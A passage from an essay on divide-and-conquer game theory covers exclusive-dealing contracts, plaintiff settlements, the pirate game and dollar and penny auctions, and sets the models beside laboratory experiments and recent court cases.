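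Economists of the Chicago School argued from the 1950s onwards that a rational firm wouldn't use contracts in this way, because it would have to compensate the buyers for what they lost and so would pay 30 to gain 24. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley answered this argument in 1991 with a model that Segal and Whinston refined in 2000 (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011, *Naked exclusion in the lab*). The incumbent needs to compensate only enough buyers to make the rival's entry unprofitable.

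In the example, the incumbent offers two of the buyers slightly more than 10 each. A buyer who signs comes out just ahead whether or not the rival enters. A buyer who refuses breaks even if the rival enters and loses 10 if it doesn't. Signing is therefore dominant for both, so the incumbent pays about 20 and keeps about 4. The third buyer loses 10 and receives no payment. Together, the incumbent and the three buyers are 6 worse off than if the rival had entered.

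The two buyers who signed have no reason to regret it. The third could not have changed anything by choosing differently, so a better theory of choice would not help her. In the pivotal bribe and the two-tier bid, by contrast, everybody who accepts ends up worse off.

Suppose a regulator requires the incumbent to offer all three buyers the same amount, and the incumbent offers each of them 1. A buyer who expects the other two to sign will take the 1, because the rival will stay out whether or not she signs. A buyer who expects the other two to refuse will also refuse, because signing would mean giving up 10 to get 1. Everyone signing and everyone refusing are therefore both Nash equilibria. To be sure that the buyers sign, the incumbent would have to offer each of them more than 10, which it can't afford.

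Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion*, welcomed Segal and Whinston's improvements but wrote that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile, and that they can profitably and wastefully exclude a rival only under limited conditions. Evidence from real markets doesn't settle how often those conditions hold. Boone and colleagues found only a few field studies, most of them about beer, with mixed results.

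American courts judge exclusive contracts case by case. According to Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, a defendant will generally win unless the contracts close off at least 30% to 40% of the market. Above that level, courts also weigh factors such as how long the contracts last and whether the rival has other ways to reach customers.

### A recipe for unequal payments

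Segal (2003) extended the idea to many other situations in which one person's choice affects the rest. In the resulting scheme, summarised in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans 2023), the rule-setter ranks the players and offers each just enough to make her accept if everyone ranked before her accepts and everyone after her refuses.

In the exclusive-contract example, the first buyer needs slightly more than 10 to sign. So does the second, because her signature completes the pair that keeps the rival out. The third needs almost nothing, because the first two signatures already keep the rival out. The rule-setter ranks the identical buyers only to calculate their different offers, and can make all the offers on the same day.

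The same method can serve a good purpose. Suppose a project costs each of two people 10 to join and is worth 16 to each, but only if both join. Each might stay out for fear that the other will not join. A government can pay one of them slightly more than 10, which makes joining dominant for her, and the other then joins without a subsidy.

Heijmans shows that equal payments can be enough if the players are slightly unsure about how valuable the project is and each has her own imperfect information about it. A player on the borderline between joining and staying out then treats the other as equally likely to do either. The project is worth 8 to her on average, so a payment of 2 covers the gap. In general, the payment is

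s = c − b/2

where c is the cost of joining and b is what a successful project is worth to the player. The government pays 2 to each, or 4 in total, instead of 10 to one. Each player knows that the other has received the same offer, so a small payment makes each of them more confident in the other. For this to work, the offers have to be public.

### Settling with many plaintiffs

People who sue the same defendant often share costs, such as the fee for an expert witness, so each would have to pay more if the others settled. Spier and Che (2008) found in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* that when the defendant makes simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers to such plaintiffs, they settle for less than their claims are jointly worth.

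Suppose three plaintiffs would each win 100 at trial, and the case costs 120 to bring however many of them take part. If all three sue, they clear 180, or 60 each. If only two sue, they clear 40 each. A plaintiff suing alone would lose 20, so she would drop the case.

The defendant offers the first plaintiff slightly more than 60, the most she could net at trial, and she accepts. The second plaintiff foresees this and knows that she can now net at most 40 at trial, so the defendant offers her slightly more than that. The third would be suing alone and will accept almost any offer. The defendant settles all three claims for about 100, although they were worth 180 to the plaintiffs after costs and would have cost him 300 in damages.

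The plaintiffs need to do more reasoning than in the two-tier bid, because only the first has a dominant strategy. The second has to predict the first's choice, and the third has to predict both of the others' choices. If the second plaintiff wrongly expected the first to refuse, she might hold out for 60.

Spier and Che found that the problem is worse when there are more plaintiffs, and also when the plaintiffs make the offers themselves. Settling saves the cost of a trial, which is 120 in this example, but a defendant who expects to pay 100 for causing 300 of harm has less reason to be careful.

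Plaintiffs can do better if they bind themselves in advance. They might agree to accept or reject any settlement by a vote, so nobody has to fear being the last one left. They could also agree to share what they receive, or sign a covenant not to accept unequal offers. With a covenant, the defendant could still offer 50 to everyone, and plaintiffs who expected each other to settle would still accept. But refusing together would now be an equilibrium, worth 60 to each.

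### Bribes, penalties and silence

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that the maxim covers several different but related mechanisms. They sort these using two games, the stag hunt and the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both, an outsider who would be harmed if the players cooperated can sabotage their communications, bribe them or penalise them.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag worth 10 to each if both hunt it. Either can catch a hare worth 6 on her own, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. A causal decision theorist hunts the stag only if she thinks the other hunter is more than 60% likely to do so.

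A landowner who wants to keep his deer could stop the hunters from talking and hope that each loses confidence in the other. He could also pay 2 for every hare, which raises the confidence each hunter needs in the other to chase the stag from 60% to 80%. If he instead offers just one hunter slightly more than 4 for catching a hare, she will go for the hare whatever she expects the other to do. The other hunter won't chase the stag alone, so she also goes for a hare, without being paid. Fining one hunter slightly more than 4 for chasing the stag has the same effect and costs the landowner nothing. The exclusive contracts with equal offers were also a stag hunt, in which refusing to sign corresponded to chasing the stag.

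The repeated prisoner's dilemma differs because the players rely on the threat of future punishment. Suppose Red and Green meet again for the token trade from the first section, and after each round there is a 60% chance of another. Each gives her token until the other keeps hers, then never gives again. Causal decision theorists can continue to cooperate this way because a player's choice now affects what the other does later. If both always give, each can expect a total of $500. A player who keeps her token gets $300 at once and $100 in each later round, for an expected total of $450.

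Cooperation is therefore better by only $50. If an outsider secretly offers Red $51 to keep her token once, she accepts, and Green's expected total falls from $500 to $150. If the outsider can impose penalties, he can charge each player $21 every time they give. Giving is then worth $447.50, so neither player gives and he never collects the charge. In a larger group, he might do as much damage by preventing members from telling each other who broke the agreement.

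Posner and colleagues apply these ideas to subjects including labour law, the separation of powers and imperial rule. But setting people against each other can also reduce what there is to take from them. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a model by Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror demands tribute from groups that divide their effort between production, resistance and fighting each other. Conflict between the groups weakens resistance, so the conqueror can take a larger share of what they produce. But they also produce less, and in the model this loss always outweighs the gain from the larger share. Kenkel found that a conqueror can profit from existing divisions but would generally prefer a united population. The exception is a place with abundant natural resources and unproductive groups, where fighting destroys little of the wealth the conqueror wants.

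### What buyers did in the laboratory

In 2010, Boone and colleagues tested the theory of exclusive contracts on students in Copenhagen. Each student played 20 rounds as either a seller or one of two buyers, with new partners each time. If both buyers refused the seller's offers, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If at least one accepted, both buyers earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus those payments. One buyer's acceptance was therefore enough to keep the seller's rival out, which reduced each buyer's earnings by 335 points before any payment.

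In one version, the seller had to offer both buyers the same amount. Exclusion was possible but not certain, because the seller couldn't afford to pay both buyers more than 335. In another version, the offers could differ, and the seller could in theory guarantee exclusion by offering one buyer 336 and the other nothing. Both buyers saw both offers before choosing.

| | Equal offers | Unequal offers allowed |
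|---|---|---|
| Predicted exclusion | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 100% |
| Observed exclusion | 53% | 59% |
| Average payments when exclusion succeeded | 286 | 254 |
| Seller's average profit | 143 | 166 |

The difference between 53% and 59% was not statistically significant. One reason is that sellers who were free to discriminate used the divide-and-conquer offer only 27% of the time. Nearly all their other offers left the buyers in a stag hunt, in which both could still do better by refusing together.

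Sellers had good reason to be wary of the theoretically perfect offer, which earned them an average of 119 points, against 183 for all other offers. They did best, earning 208, when they offered both buyers between 36 and 236 points each. Buyers also rejected 29% of the offers above 335, even though accepting was the dominant strategy. They may have done this out of generosity, since a buyer who refuses 336 points gives up only one point and can spare the other buyer a loss of 335. A seller who offers barely more than a buyer's own loss is assuming that she cares only about her own points. Boone and colleagues found that approaching the buyers one at a time was more effective, as the next section discusses.

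In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) ran a similar experiment but let some pairs of buyers send each other non-binding messages about what they intended to do before they chose. When sellers had to make equal offers, this communication reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more. When sellers could make unequal offers to buyers who could communicate, they made divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than with equal offers.

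This pattern makes sense if talk works by changing what people expect of each other. With equal offers, refusing together is already an equilibrium, and each buyer only needs reassurance that the other will refuse. But if signing is dominant for one of them, reassurance makes no difference.

In *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, Smith (2011) had all sellers make equal offers and varied the number of buyers. Smith reports that the number of buyers had no significant effect on exclusion. Exclusion was less common when the seller needed a larger fraction of buyers to sign, or when buyers could talk.

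Landeo and Spier also compared offers chosen by a human seller with offers set by a computer that copied the pattern from an earlier human session. Buyers knew which kind of seller they faced, and exclusion was significantly more common with a human seller. The buyers' monetary incentives were the same in both cases, so neither CDT nor standard game theory predicts a difference if buyers care only about money. Landeo suggests that buyers may have wanted to reciprocate when a person made what seemed a fair offer.

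In these experiments, no participant played the rival who would be shut out. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth participant as the rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused. Exclusion was still more common when a human seller made the offers than when a computer set them. But when the rival could send messages to the buyers, the buyers were better at refusing together, and sellers made more generous offers.

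The evidence on secret offers is less consistent. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008), an earlier version of their first study, reports that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably. Boone and colleagues also tried secret simultaneous offers and found no significant change in how often exclusion occurred, although exclusion cost sellers less than it did with equal offers.

### Debt exchanges that favour some creditors

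Companies in financial trouble now use similar tactics on their lenders. Suppose a company has assets worth 60 and owes 30 to each of three lenders, who all have equal claims. If it failed today, each would recover 20. The company offers to swap each old loan of 30 for a new loan of 25 that it must repay before any of the old ones. Under the loan contract, the swap goes ahead if two lenders agree. A lender can expect to recover these amounts:

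| What the other two do | She refuses | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accepts | 20 | 20 |
| One accepts | 20 | 25 |
| Both accept | 10 | 20 |

Accepting is weakly dominant. If all three lenders accept, none gains priority over the others and each would still recover 20, but the company has reduced its debt from 90 to 75. If its business later improves enough to repay everyone in full, each lender will have lost 5. The 10 in the bottom row corresponds to the $90 share in the takeover.

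The company can also invite only two of the lenders. Each of them then recovers 25, and the third recovers 10. The two invited lenders approve the change, so the third has to seek protection under the original contract or in court.

Serta Simmons Bedding, an American mattress maker, made an exchange of this kind with a majority of its lenders in 2020. Its loan agreement generally required lenders to share repayments in proportion to what they were owed, but made an exception for "open market" purchases of loans. On 31 December 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that this exception covered purchases on the established market for such loans, not a private deal with chosen lenders.

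On the same day, a New York appeals court largely upheld a similar exchange by the telecommunications company Mitel. Mitel's contract allowed it to purchase loans and did not require it to do so on the open market. The two decisions left companies free to favour some lenders over others where their contracts permit it, so lenders have to read the exceptions closely before they lend. Some lenders also sign agreements with each other to refuse separate deals.

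Bankruptcy law protects creditors somewhat better, because a reorganisation plan must generally treat creditors in the same class equally. In September 2025, a federal district court in Texas applied this rule to ConvergeOne, a technology services company. Its plan had given a majority group of lenders the exclusive right to guarantee a new share issue on profitable terms. The court held that the company could not offer that opportunity to only some of the lenders in a class.

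## Choosing the order in which people decide

A rule-setter who controls the order of moves can often avoid paying large bribes. If the people who choose last have predictable incentives, those who choose earlier can work out what will happen whatever they do, and may comply for a very small bribe.

### The pirate game

A pirate captain and his four mates have stolen $17,000 in $20 bills. The captain proposes a way to divide it, and all five vote. If at least half vote yes, they divide the money as he proposed. If not, the captain walks the plank, the first mate becomes captain and makes a new proposal, and so on down the ranks. Each pirate wants first to stay alive and then to get as much money as he can. If he would get the same amount either way, he prefers that the captain drown.

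Backward induction starts with the case where only the third and fourth mates are left alive. The third mate proposes to keep everything. His own vote is half the total, so the proposal passes and the fourth mate gets nothing.

With three pirates left, the second mate needs one vote besides his own. The fourth mate will get nothing if the proposal fails, so $20 is enough to get his vote.

With four left, the first mate also needs one more vote. He offers $20 to the third mate, who would get nothing under the second mate. The same $20 would not win over the fourth mate, who can get $20 from the second mate and see the first mate drown as well.

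With all five alive, the captain needs two more votes. The second and fourth mates would get nothing under the first mate, so the captain offers each of them $20.

| Pirates left | Captain | First mate | Second mate | Third mate | Fourth mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | – | – | – | $17,000 | $0 |
| Three | – | – | $16,980 | $0 | $20 |
| Four | – | $16,980 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Five | $16,960 | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20 |

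The captain wins by three votes to two and keeps $16,960.

The mates would do far better if they drowned him and split the money equally, getting about $4,250 each. But once he was dead, the first mate could keep $16,980 by offering the third mate $20, and the third mate would accept because he would get nothing under the second mate's proposal. The mates would need a contract that forced the first mate to propose the equal split.

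The solution also depends on how the pirates vote when they expect their votes to make no difference. *Are You Smarter Than Google?* (2015), a post on the blog The Big Questions, discusses a version of the puzzle. In the comments, a reader points out another Nash equilibrium, in which the top pirate takes everything and everyone votes yes, because no single pirate can change the result by voting no. Ruling it out requires assuming that each pirate votes as if his vote would decide the outcome.

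### A board that votes itself out

The second takeover story in Dixit and Nalebuff's book relies on the order of voting. A raider has bought 51% of a company, and the founding family owns the rest. The company's five directors serve for life, and only the board can remove a director. One seat has gone to an ally of the raider, but the other four directors oppose him. They vote in order from the newest to the most senior, so the ally votes first. He proposes a motion that needs three votes to pass and has these consequences:

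| Result | Directors who voted yes | Directors who voted no |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Resign with compensation | – |
| 4–1 | Keep their seats | Leaves with nothing |
| 3–2 | Keep their seats and each receive 17% of the company | Leave with nothing |
| Motion fails | Keep their seats | Keep their seats |

The 17% is a third of the raider's stock.

The most senior director votes last. If two directors have already voted yes, she can pass the motion with a third yes vote and collect 17% of the company. If three or four have, the motion has already passed, and she would get nothing by voting no. She therefore votes yes whenever at least two others have.

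The second most senior director can predict this, so she also votes yes. If only the ally has voted yes so far, she knows that if she votes yes, the last director will supply the third vote and they will both get the stock. If there are already two or three yes votes, the motion will pass without her vote, and she would lose everything by voting no.

The two newer opponents can foresee both of these votes, which are enough to pass the motion when added to the ally's. A newer director who voted no would leave with nothing, so both vote yes as well, and all five directors resign.

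If the directors voted simultaneously, all four opponents voting no would be a Nash equilibrium, because if one of them switched to yes, the motion would get only two votes. Voting in order removes this equilibrium. If the first two opponents vote no, the third gains by voting yes because she knows the fourth will join her.

The story's weak point is its assumption that the ally can bind the company to the prizes. The stock belongs to the raider, and the board can't force him to give it away by passing a motion. He would be very reluctant to, because he would lose control of the company. To make the prize credible, he would have to sign a separate contract before the vote. A court might also refuse to let the board punish directors for voting no.

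If he did sign, the directors could use the contract against him. The two most senior could vote yes and the other two no, which would give the yes voters 34% of the company between them. Together with the family's 49%, that would be enough to elect the two who voted no back to the board. The raider would have given away all his stock for nothing, though the plan requires the two who lose their seats to trust the two who keep them.

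### One bullet and a hundred prisoners

A guard with a single bullet is watching 100 prisoners, each of whom will run if she has any chance of surviving. If they all run and he shoots at random, each has a 99% chance of getting away. As a solution, a reader on the discussion page for Boing Boing's *One bullet, 100 prisoners* proposes that the guard number the prisoners and announce that he will shoot the lowest-numbered one who tries to escape.

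Prisoner 1 stays, because the guard would certainly shoot her if she ran. Prisoner 2 knows that prisoner 1 will stay, so she expects to be shot if she runs, and she stays too. The same reasoning applies to each prisoner up to prisoner 100, so nobody tries to escape.

The prisoners can all decide at the same time, because the guard fixes only the order in which he would punish them. Without that order, everybody running and everybody staying are both equilibria. His announcement is easy to believe because, if several prisoners run, he can shoot only one of them and loses nothing by choosing the one with the lowest number.

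The reasoning is fragile, though, because prisoner 100 has to be sure that none of the other 99 will run. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of running by mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Prisoner 100 would run because of that chance, since she could escape unharmed if someone else ran too.

Tax collectors who can't pursue everybody have a similar problem. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon show that random enforcement can lead to either of two equilibria, one where most people pay and the government has enough capacity to deter the rest, and another where so few pay that the government can't keep up and its threats don't deter people. If the government instead pursues people in a fixed order of priority, widespread payment can become the only outcome consistent with everyone reasoning correctly about everyone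 else.

The same economists (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) tested a more practical version on property taxes in a district of Lima, Peru. They ranked taxpayers by how much the district could expect to collect relative to the enforcement capacity each case would use. The district then threatened them in small batches, so that it could carry out its threats. When people in one batch paid, it used the spare capacity to threaten the next. A taxpayer therefore didn't have to predict what thousands of others would do.

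The trial covered 13,432 taxpayers and compared this method with the district's usual policy. In an earlier summary, Del Carpio, Chassang and Kapon reported that the new method raised 9.4% more revenue over five months. Kapon and colleagues then used a model of taxpayers' behaviour to estimate that it would raise revenue by 11.3% if the number of collection actions were held constant.

### Signing up buyers one at a time

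The last section's three buyers each lose 10 if two of them sign exclusive contracts, which keeps a cheaper rival out. Suppose the seller now gains 25 from excluding the rival. Exclusion still costs him about 20 if he makes all his offers at once.

Now suppose he approaches the buyers one at a time, and each knows what the earlier ones did. If the first buyer refuses, he can still pay each of the other two slightly more than 10 to sign. That costs him about 20 and brings in 25, so he will do it. The first buyer will lose 10 whether or not she signs, so she signs for a token sum.

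The second buyer is in the same position. If she refuses, the seller will pay the third buyer slightly more than 10 to complete the pair, so she also signs for a token sum. The seller has excluded his rival for almost nothing, and the buyers have lost a total of 30.

If exclusion is worth only 15 to the seller, the first buyer has more power. If she refused, he would have to pay the other two about 20, more than he would gain, so the market would stay open. He therefore has to pay her about 10 to sign. That money is then spent whatever happens next, so if the second buyer refused, the seller would still pay the third 10 to gain 15. Since refusing would not keep the market open, the second buyer signs for a token sum. The seller pays about 10 in total and keeps about 5.

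| Seller's gain from exclusion | All offers at once | One buyer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | Excludes the rival for about 20 | Excludes the rival for almost nothing |
| Between 10 and 20 | Can't afford to guarantee exclusion | Excludes the rival for about 10 |
| Less than 10 | Can't afford to guarantee exclusion | Can't afford exclusion |

The seller doesn't need to commit to anything in advance. He only has to persuade each buyer that he would act in his own interest when the time came, whereas Dal Bó's developer has to persuade voters that she would keep some very expensive promises. The buyers could defeat the seller with a contract that prevented any of them from signing.

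The method works less well if one customer is much bigger than the rest. *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) studies markets with a "veto buyer", who is so large that the rival will enter unless she signs. The seller has to compensate her in full.

Suppose two small buyers would each lose 10 from exclusion, and a large buyer with a veto would lose 30. The seller would gain 9 from each small buyer and 27 from the large one. If he makes his offers simultaneously, he pays the large buyer 30, gains 45 in total and keeps 15.

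If the seller can approach the buyers one at a time, he starts with the small ones. Each knows that if she refuses, he will pay the large buyer 30 to sign, because exclusion will then bring him at least another 36. She would lose 10 anyway, so she signs without being paid. Once both small buyers have signed, he can charge them high prices even if the rival enters. Exclusion would then bring him only the 27 from the large buyer, so he doesn't pay her 30. The rival enters and the large buyer gets the lower price, but the small buyers have each given up 10, and the seller keeps 18.

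### Why the first buyer often refuses

These solutions require common knowledge of self-interest, meaning that each person cares only about their own payoff, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The solutions also assume that people can't sign contracts with each other and won't give up money out of spite.

Moderate spite wouldn't save the pirates. If each valued the current captain's death at $500, the price of a vote would rise from $20 to $520, and the captain would still keep $15,960. He would be in more trouble if his crew insisted on a fair share. Another reader of The Big Questions thought that pirates "seem more like chumps" if they would take one coin when an equal split would give them ten.

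Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that many people agree. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. By backward induction, the second player should accept any positive amount. But Boone and colleagues report that people are more likely to accept larger offers, and that most proposers offer a substantial share. Some people may refuse low offers out of anger, and others as a deliberate policy.

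Economists have also run experiments on legislative bargaining, in which a committee member proposes how to divide a budget and a majority must approve. Proposers tend to keep more than the other members get, but less than the theory predicts.

Boone and colleagues tested the sequential version of exclusive contracts in the Copenhagen experiment from the last section. One signature was enough to keep the rival out, and each buyer then lost 335 points, not counting any payment from the seller. The seller made an offer to the first buyer, learned her answer, and then made an offer to the second buyer, who also knew that answer. The second buyer could see how much the seller had offered the first in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

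If the first buyer refuses, the seller can offer the second buyer 336 points, which she should accept because it is one point more than she loses. The first buyer should therefore sign for nothing, or for a single point.

| | Predicted | First offer public | First offer secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 100% | 81% | 74% |
| Average offer to the first buyer | 0 or 1 | 182 | 186 |
| Average payments when exclusion succeeded | 0 or 1 | 248 | 261 |
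| Seller's average profit | About 500 | 214 | 194 |

Sellers achieved exclusion significantly more often when they approached buyers in sequence than when they made unequal offers simultaneously (59%). But they still had to offer first buyers a lot. First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and they accepted only about 60% of offers between 136 and 235.

These refusals might look like anger at a mean offer, but they often worked. When the first buyer refused, the second buyer also refused 49% of the time in the public version and 57% in the secret one, which kept the market open. A first buyer who cares only about points should compare the payment with

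her loss from exclusion × the chance that refusing will prevent it

At those average rates, refusing was worth about 164 points in the public version and 191 in the secret one. A causal decision theorist who knew these rates would have turned down a small offer too. In the earlier example with three buyers, a payment of 0.01 is enough only if the first buyer is more than 99.9% sure that exclusion will follow if she refuses.

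Refusing worked partly because sellers didn't always carry out the last step of the plan. After a first refusal, they offered the second buyer more than 335 points only 64% of the time in the public version and 56% in the secret one. A seller who paid 336 would have kept 164 points, compared with 50 if the rival entered, but some sellers apparently risked offering less. Second buyers also refused 25% to 30% of the offers above 335, perhaps out of the same generosity as buyers in the simultaneous version.

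Once the first buyer had signed, sellers behaved much more as predicted, offering the second buyer an average of only 6 points in the public version and 4 in the secret one.

Boone and colleagues suggest that the seller and the first buyer may have shared the gains from their deal. If the seller split the gains equally with each buyer, he would pay the first buyer about 196 points, which is close to the average offers. Under the same rule, he would offer the second buyer about 393 after a refusal, but the actual average was under 280.

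Over the 20 rounds, the cost of exclusion fell in the public version, bringing behaviour somewhat closer to the theory. Players' experience before the game may also matter. In a previous experiment by Boone and colleagues, everyone played the version with equal offers first. Approaching buyers in sequence then increased exclusion only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers who had done well in the earlier game may have come to expect more.

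Boone and colleagues see no reason to stagger exclusive contracts meant to improve efficiency, so they think antitrust authorities should be on high alert when a suspected firm does so. Chen and Zápal use their veto buyers to show that such contracts can do harm even if a rival enters the market.

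## How the presentation of a game changes play

The pirate captain and the seller of exclusive contracts relied on the order in which people had to choose. A rule-setter can instead change only how a game looks to the players. An attractive first step may keep a short-sighted player from noticing where later steps lead. A name or an announcement may change what the players expect of each other.

An ideal causal decision theorist thinks through the later moves before she makes her first, so she doesn't choose a first move just because it looks attractive. But she still has to predict what other people will do, and the presentation of the game can change her prediction.

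### Bidding for a dollar

In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) introduced an auction in which a dollar bill can sell for more than a dollar. Bids go up in steps of five cents, and the highest bidder pays her bid and gets the dollar. The second-highest bidder must also pay her bid, but gets nothing.

Red bids five cents, hoping to make 95. Green bids ten cents for much the same reason. Red is now trailing, and can either stop and lose her five cents or bid 15. The trailing bidder faces a similar choice after every bid:

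| Trailing bid and top bid | Result if she stops | Result if she raises and wins |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 and $0.10 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 |
| $0.50 and $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 and $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $1.95 and $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 |

By the second row, the auctioneer is sure of a profit, because the two bids add up to $1.05. By the third row, neither bidder can make money, but the trailing bidder still does 90 cents better by winning than by stopping, and no rule ends the auction.

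Raising costs the trailing bidder another ten cents, and she wins a dollar if her rival then gives up. Raising is therefore worthwhile whenever she thinks her rival is more than 10% likely to give up. The money she has already bid makes no difference, since she has to pay it either way. A bid above a dollar can therefore be sensible when she makes it. If she made a mistake, it was opening the bidding without considering what her rival would do next.

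*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik's advice to gather a large crowd for the auction, preferably at a party "when spirits are high", so that people don't start calculating until after at least two bids.

### Why foresighted bidders don't lose on average

Suppose Red and Green each have $2.50 and both know this. They can raise the bid by any multiple of five cents, and neither bids if she would do equally well by staying silent. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) showed that the first bidder should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid.

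Backward induction gives the solution. A bid of $2.50 wins because the other player can't top it. If Red has bid $1.55 and Green tops it, Red will go to $2.50, since it is worth paying another 95 cents to win a dollar. A bid of $1.55 therefore also wins if Green has bid no more than $1.50, because she could beat it only by going to $2.50 herself, which would cost her at least another dollar.

By the same reasoning, if Red has bid 60 cents and Green tops it with a bid below $1.55, Red will pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. Green could win only by bidding at least $1.55 straight away, which is too much to pay for a dollar. So she stays silent, and Red makes 40 cents at the auctioneer's expense.

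If Red opened with only 55 cents, Green could bid 60. Red would then have to pay another dollar to reach $1.55, so she would give up.

For other budgets, one finds the right opening bid by repeatedly subtracting 95 cents from the budget until the result is below a dollar. The right bid is 95 cents if both bidders have $2.85, but five cents if both have $2.90. The bidders therefore need to know each other's budgets to the nearest nickel.

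A dollar auction with no spending limits has more than one equilibrium. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011) shows that one bidder always raising and the other always stopping is an equilibrium. Neither bidder ever bidding is not an equilibrium, because either could then buy the dollar for five cents.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analyse equilibria in which bidders randomise. If the prize is worth v and each bid must be δ higher than the last, the trailing bidder raises with probability

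1 − 2δ/v

If a dollar bill is auctioned in five-cent steps and each bidder answers a raise with another raise 90% of the time, each raise costs the trailing bidder ten cents and has a 10% chance of winning the dollar. Raising therefore breaks even on average, so she is indifferent between raising and stopping and is willing to choose at random.

Suppose Red opens with five cents, Green tops her 95% of the time, and after that the trailing bidder raises 90% of the time. The auctioneer then collects exactly a dollar on average, but bidding goes above a dollar in about 13% of auctions, and both bidders lose money when it does. A single auction that ends above a dollar is therefore weak evidence that anybody made a mistake. A profit for the auctioneer over many auctions is much better evidence, since Ødegaard and Zheng find that no equilibrium brings in more than the prize is worth on average.

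A bidder can always stay silent and lose nothing. If she correctly predicts how everyone, including herself, will bid, she won't enter an auction in which she expects to lose money. The neighbours in Dal Bó's bribery example had no such option, because each could lose her share of the green space however she voted.

Causal decision theorists can still lose if their predictions are wrong. Suppose Red and Green each think the other has a 20% chance of stopping after any bid. Each raise then looks like a 20% chance of a dollar for ten cents, so both keep raising until one runs out of money or revises her estimate. O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may instead be a coordination failure, because the game has so many equilibria and the bidders don't know which one they are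 in.

Bidders may also be wrong about each other's motives. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when an ordinary bidder follows O'Neill's strategy against someone who wants her to lose money. In the $2.50 example, Red opens with 60 cents and a spiteful Green bids 65. Red raises to $1.55, expecting this to end the auction, but Green bids $2.50. Green loses $1.50 and Red $1.55. Waniek and colleagues found that with equal budgets, a strongly spiteful bidder can almost always win the prize while making an ordinary opponent spend most of her money.

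### What happens when people bid

Shubik reported that people often paid considerably more than a dollar. According to *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, Murnighan replicated the result in 2002. Two classes that each held four auctions in a row produced these totals from the top two bidders:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
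| **Graduate students** | $1.95 | $1.90 | $2.15 | $2.50 |
| **Undergraduates** | $2.30 | $2.05 | $4.25 | $3.50 |

Every dollar sold for nearly two dollars or more. The later auctions generally brought in more money, but fewer people took part. Only two students in each class bid in the fourth auction, compared with five graduates and six undergraduates in the first. Most of the others may have learned to stay out, leaving only those most eager to bid.

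The most famous figures come from the business professor Max Bazerman, who auctioned $20 bills to his students. According to mingtv's *How much will you give me for my $20 bill*, he earned more than $17,000 from almost 200 auctions over ten years. The top two bids supposedly never totalled less than $39 and once reached $407.

These numbers circulate mostly as anecdotes, and they are hard to reconcile. In another version, only seven of about 180 auctions brought in more than $100. If the $17,000 total is also right, the other 173 must have averaged more than $80 each. Bazerman's auctions may well have been very profitable, but the exact takings are poor evidence of how people usually bid.

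Michael James on Money's *A Tricky Auction* (2009) gives the rules Bazerman used. Bidders could not talk to each other, and every bid after the first had to be exactly $1 higher than the last. The second rule prevents the large jumps in O'Neill's solution, but it doesn't trap foresighted bidders. If two people each knew that the other had exactly $100, one could open with $2. If they both kept raising, she would be the one to bid $100, so her rival could never win and should stay silent.

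The ban on talking matters more, because the students could otherwise agree to share the prize. In *The Bazerman Auction / game theory*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one participant proposes that one student bid $1, nobody else bid, and everyone share the $20. In a class of 20, each would get about 95 cents. Without a binding contract, a student might be tempted to break the agreement by bidding $2, which would make them $18 if nobody responded.

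Penny auctions brought a similar game to many more people. On the website Swoopo, each bid cost 75 cents, usually raised the price by a small amount such as a penny, and added time to a countdown. The last person to bid before the clock ran out could buy the item at the final price, and nobody got their bid fees back.

Suppose the prize is $100 in cash and the price stays at zero. A bid breaks even if it has a 0.75% chance of winning, and if every bid breaks even, the site collects $100 on average. But *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick 2016) reports average profit margins above 50% across 166,000 Swoopo auctions. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash, Swoopo took in an average of 204% of the prize's face value. The cash auctions are especially convincing evidence of overbidding because the winners can't have had an unusual liking for the product.

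Swoopo lost money on more than half of its auctions, as one might expect when a few run very long. Augenblick found that bids were worth slightly less than they cost early in an auction and much less later, when a 75-cent bid was worth only 18 to 24 cents on average. He attributes this mainly to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep going because of what they have already spent. A causal decision theorist wouldn't commit this fallacy.

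Augenblick found that a love of risk and a love of winning also made people bid too much, but neither by itself explains why the bids became worse value as the auctions went on. Gonçalves and Fonseca's *Learning through simultaneous play* (2016) also found, in separate data on penny auctions, that the more bids people had already placed, the less likely they were to drop out.

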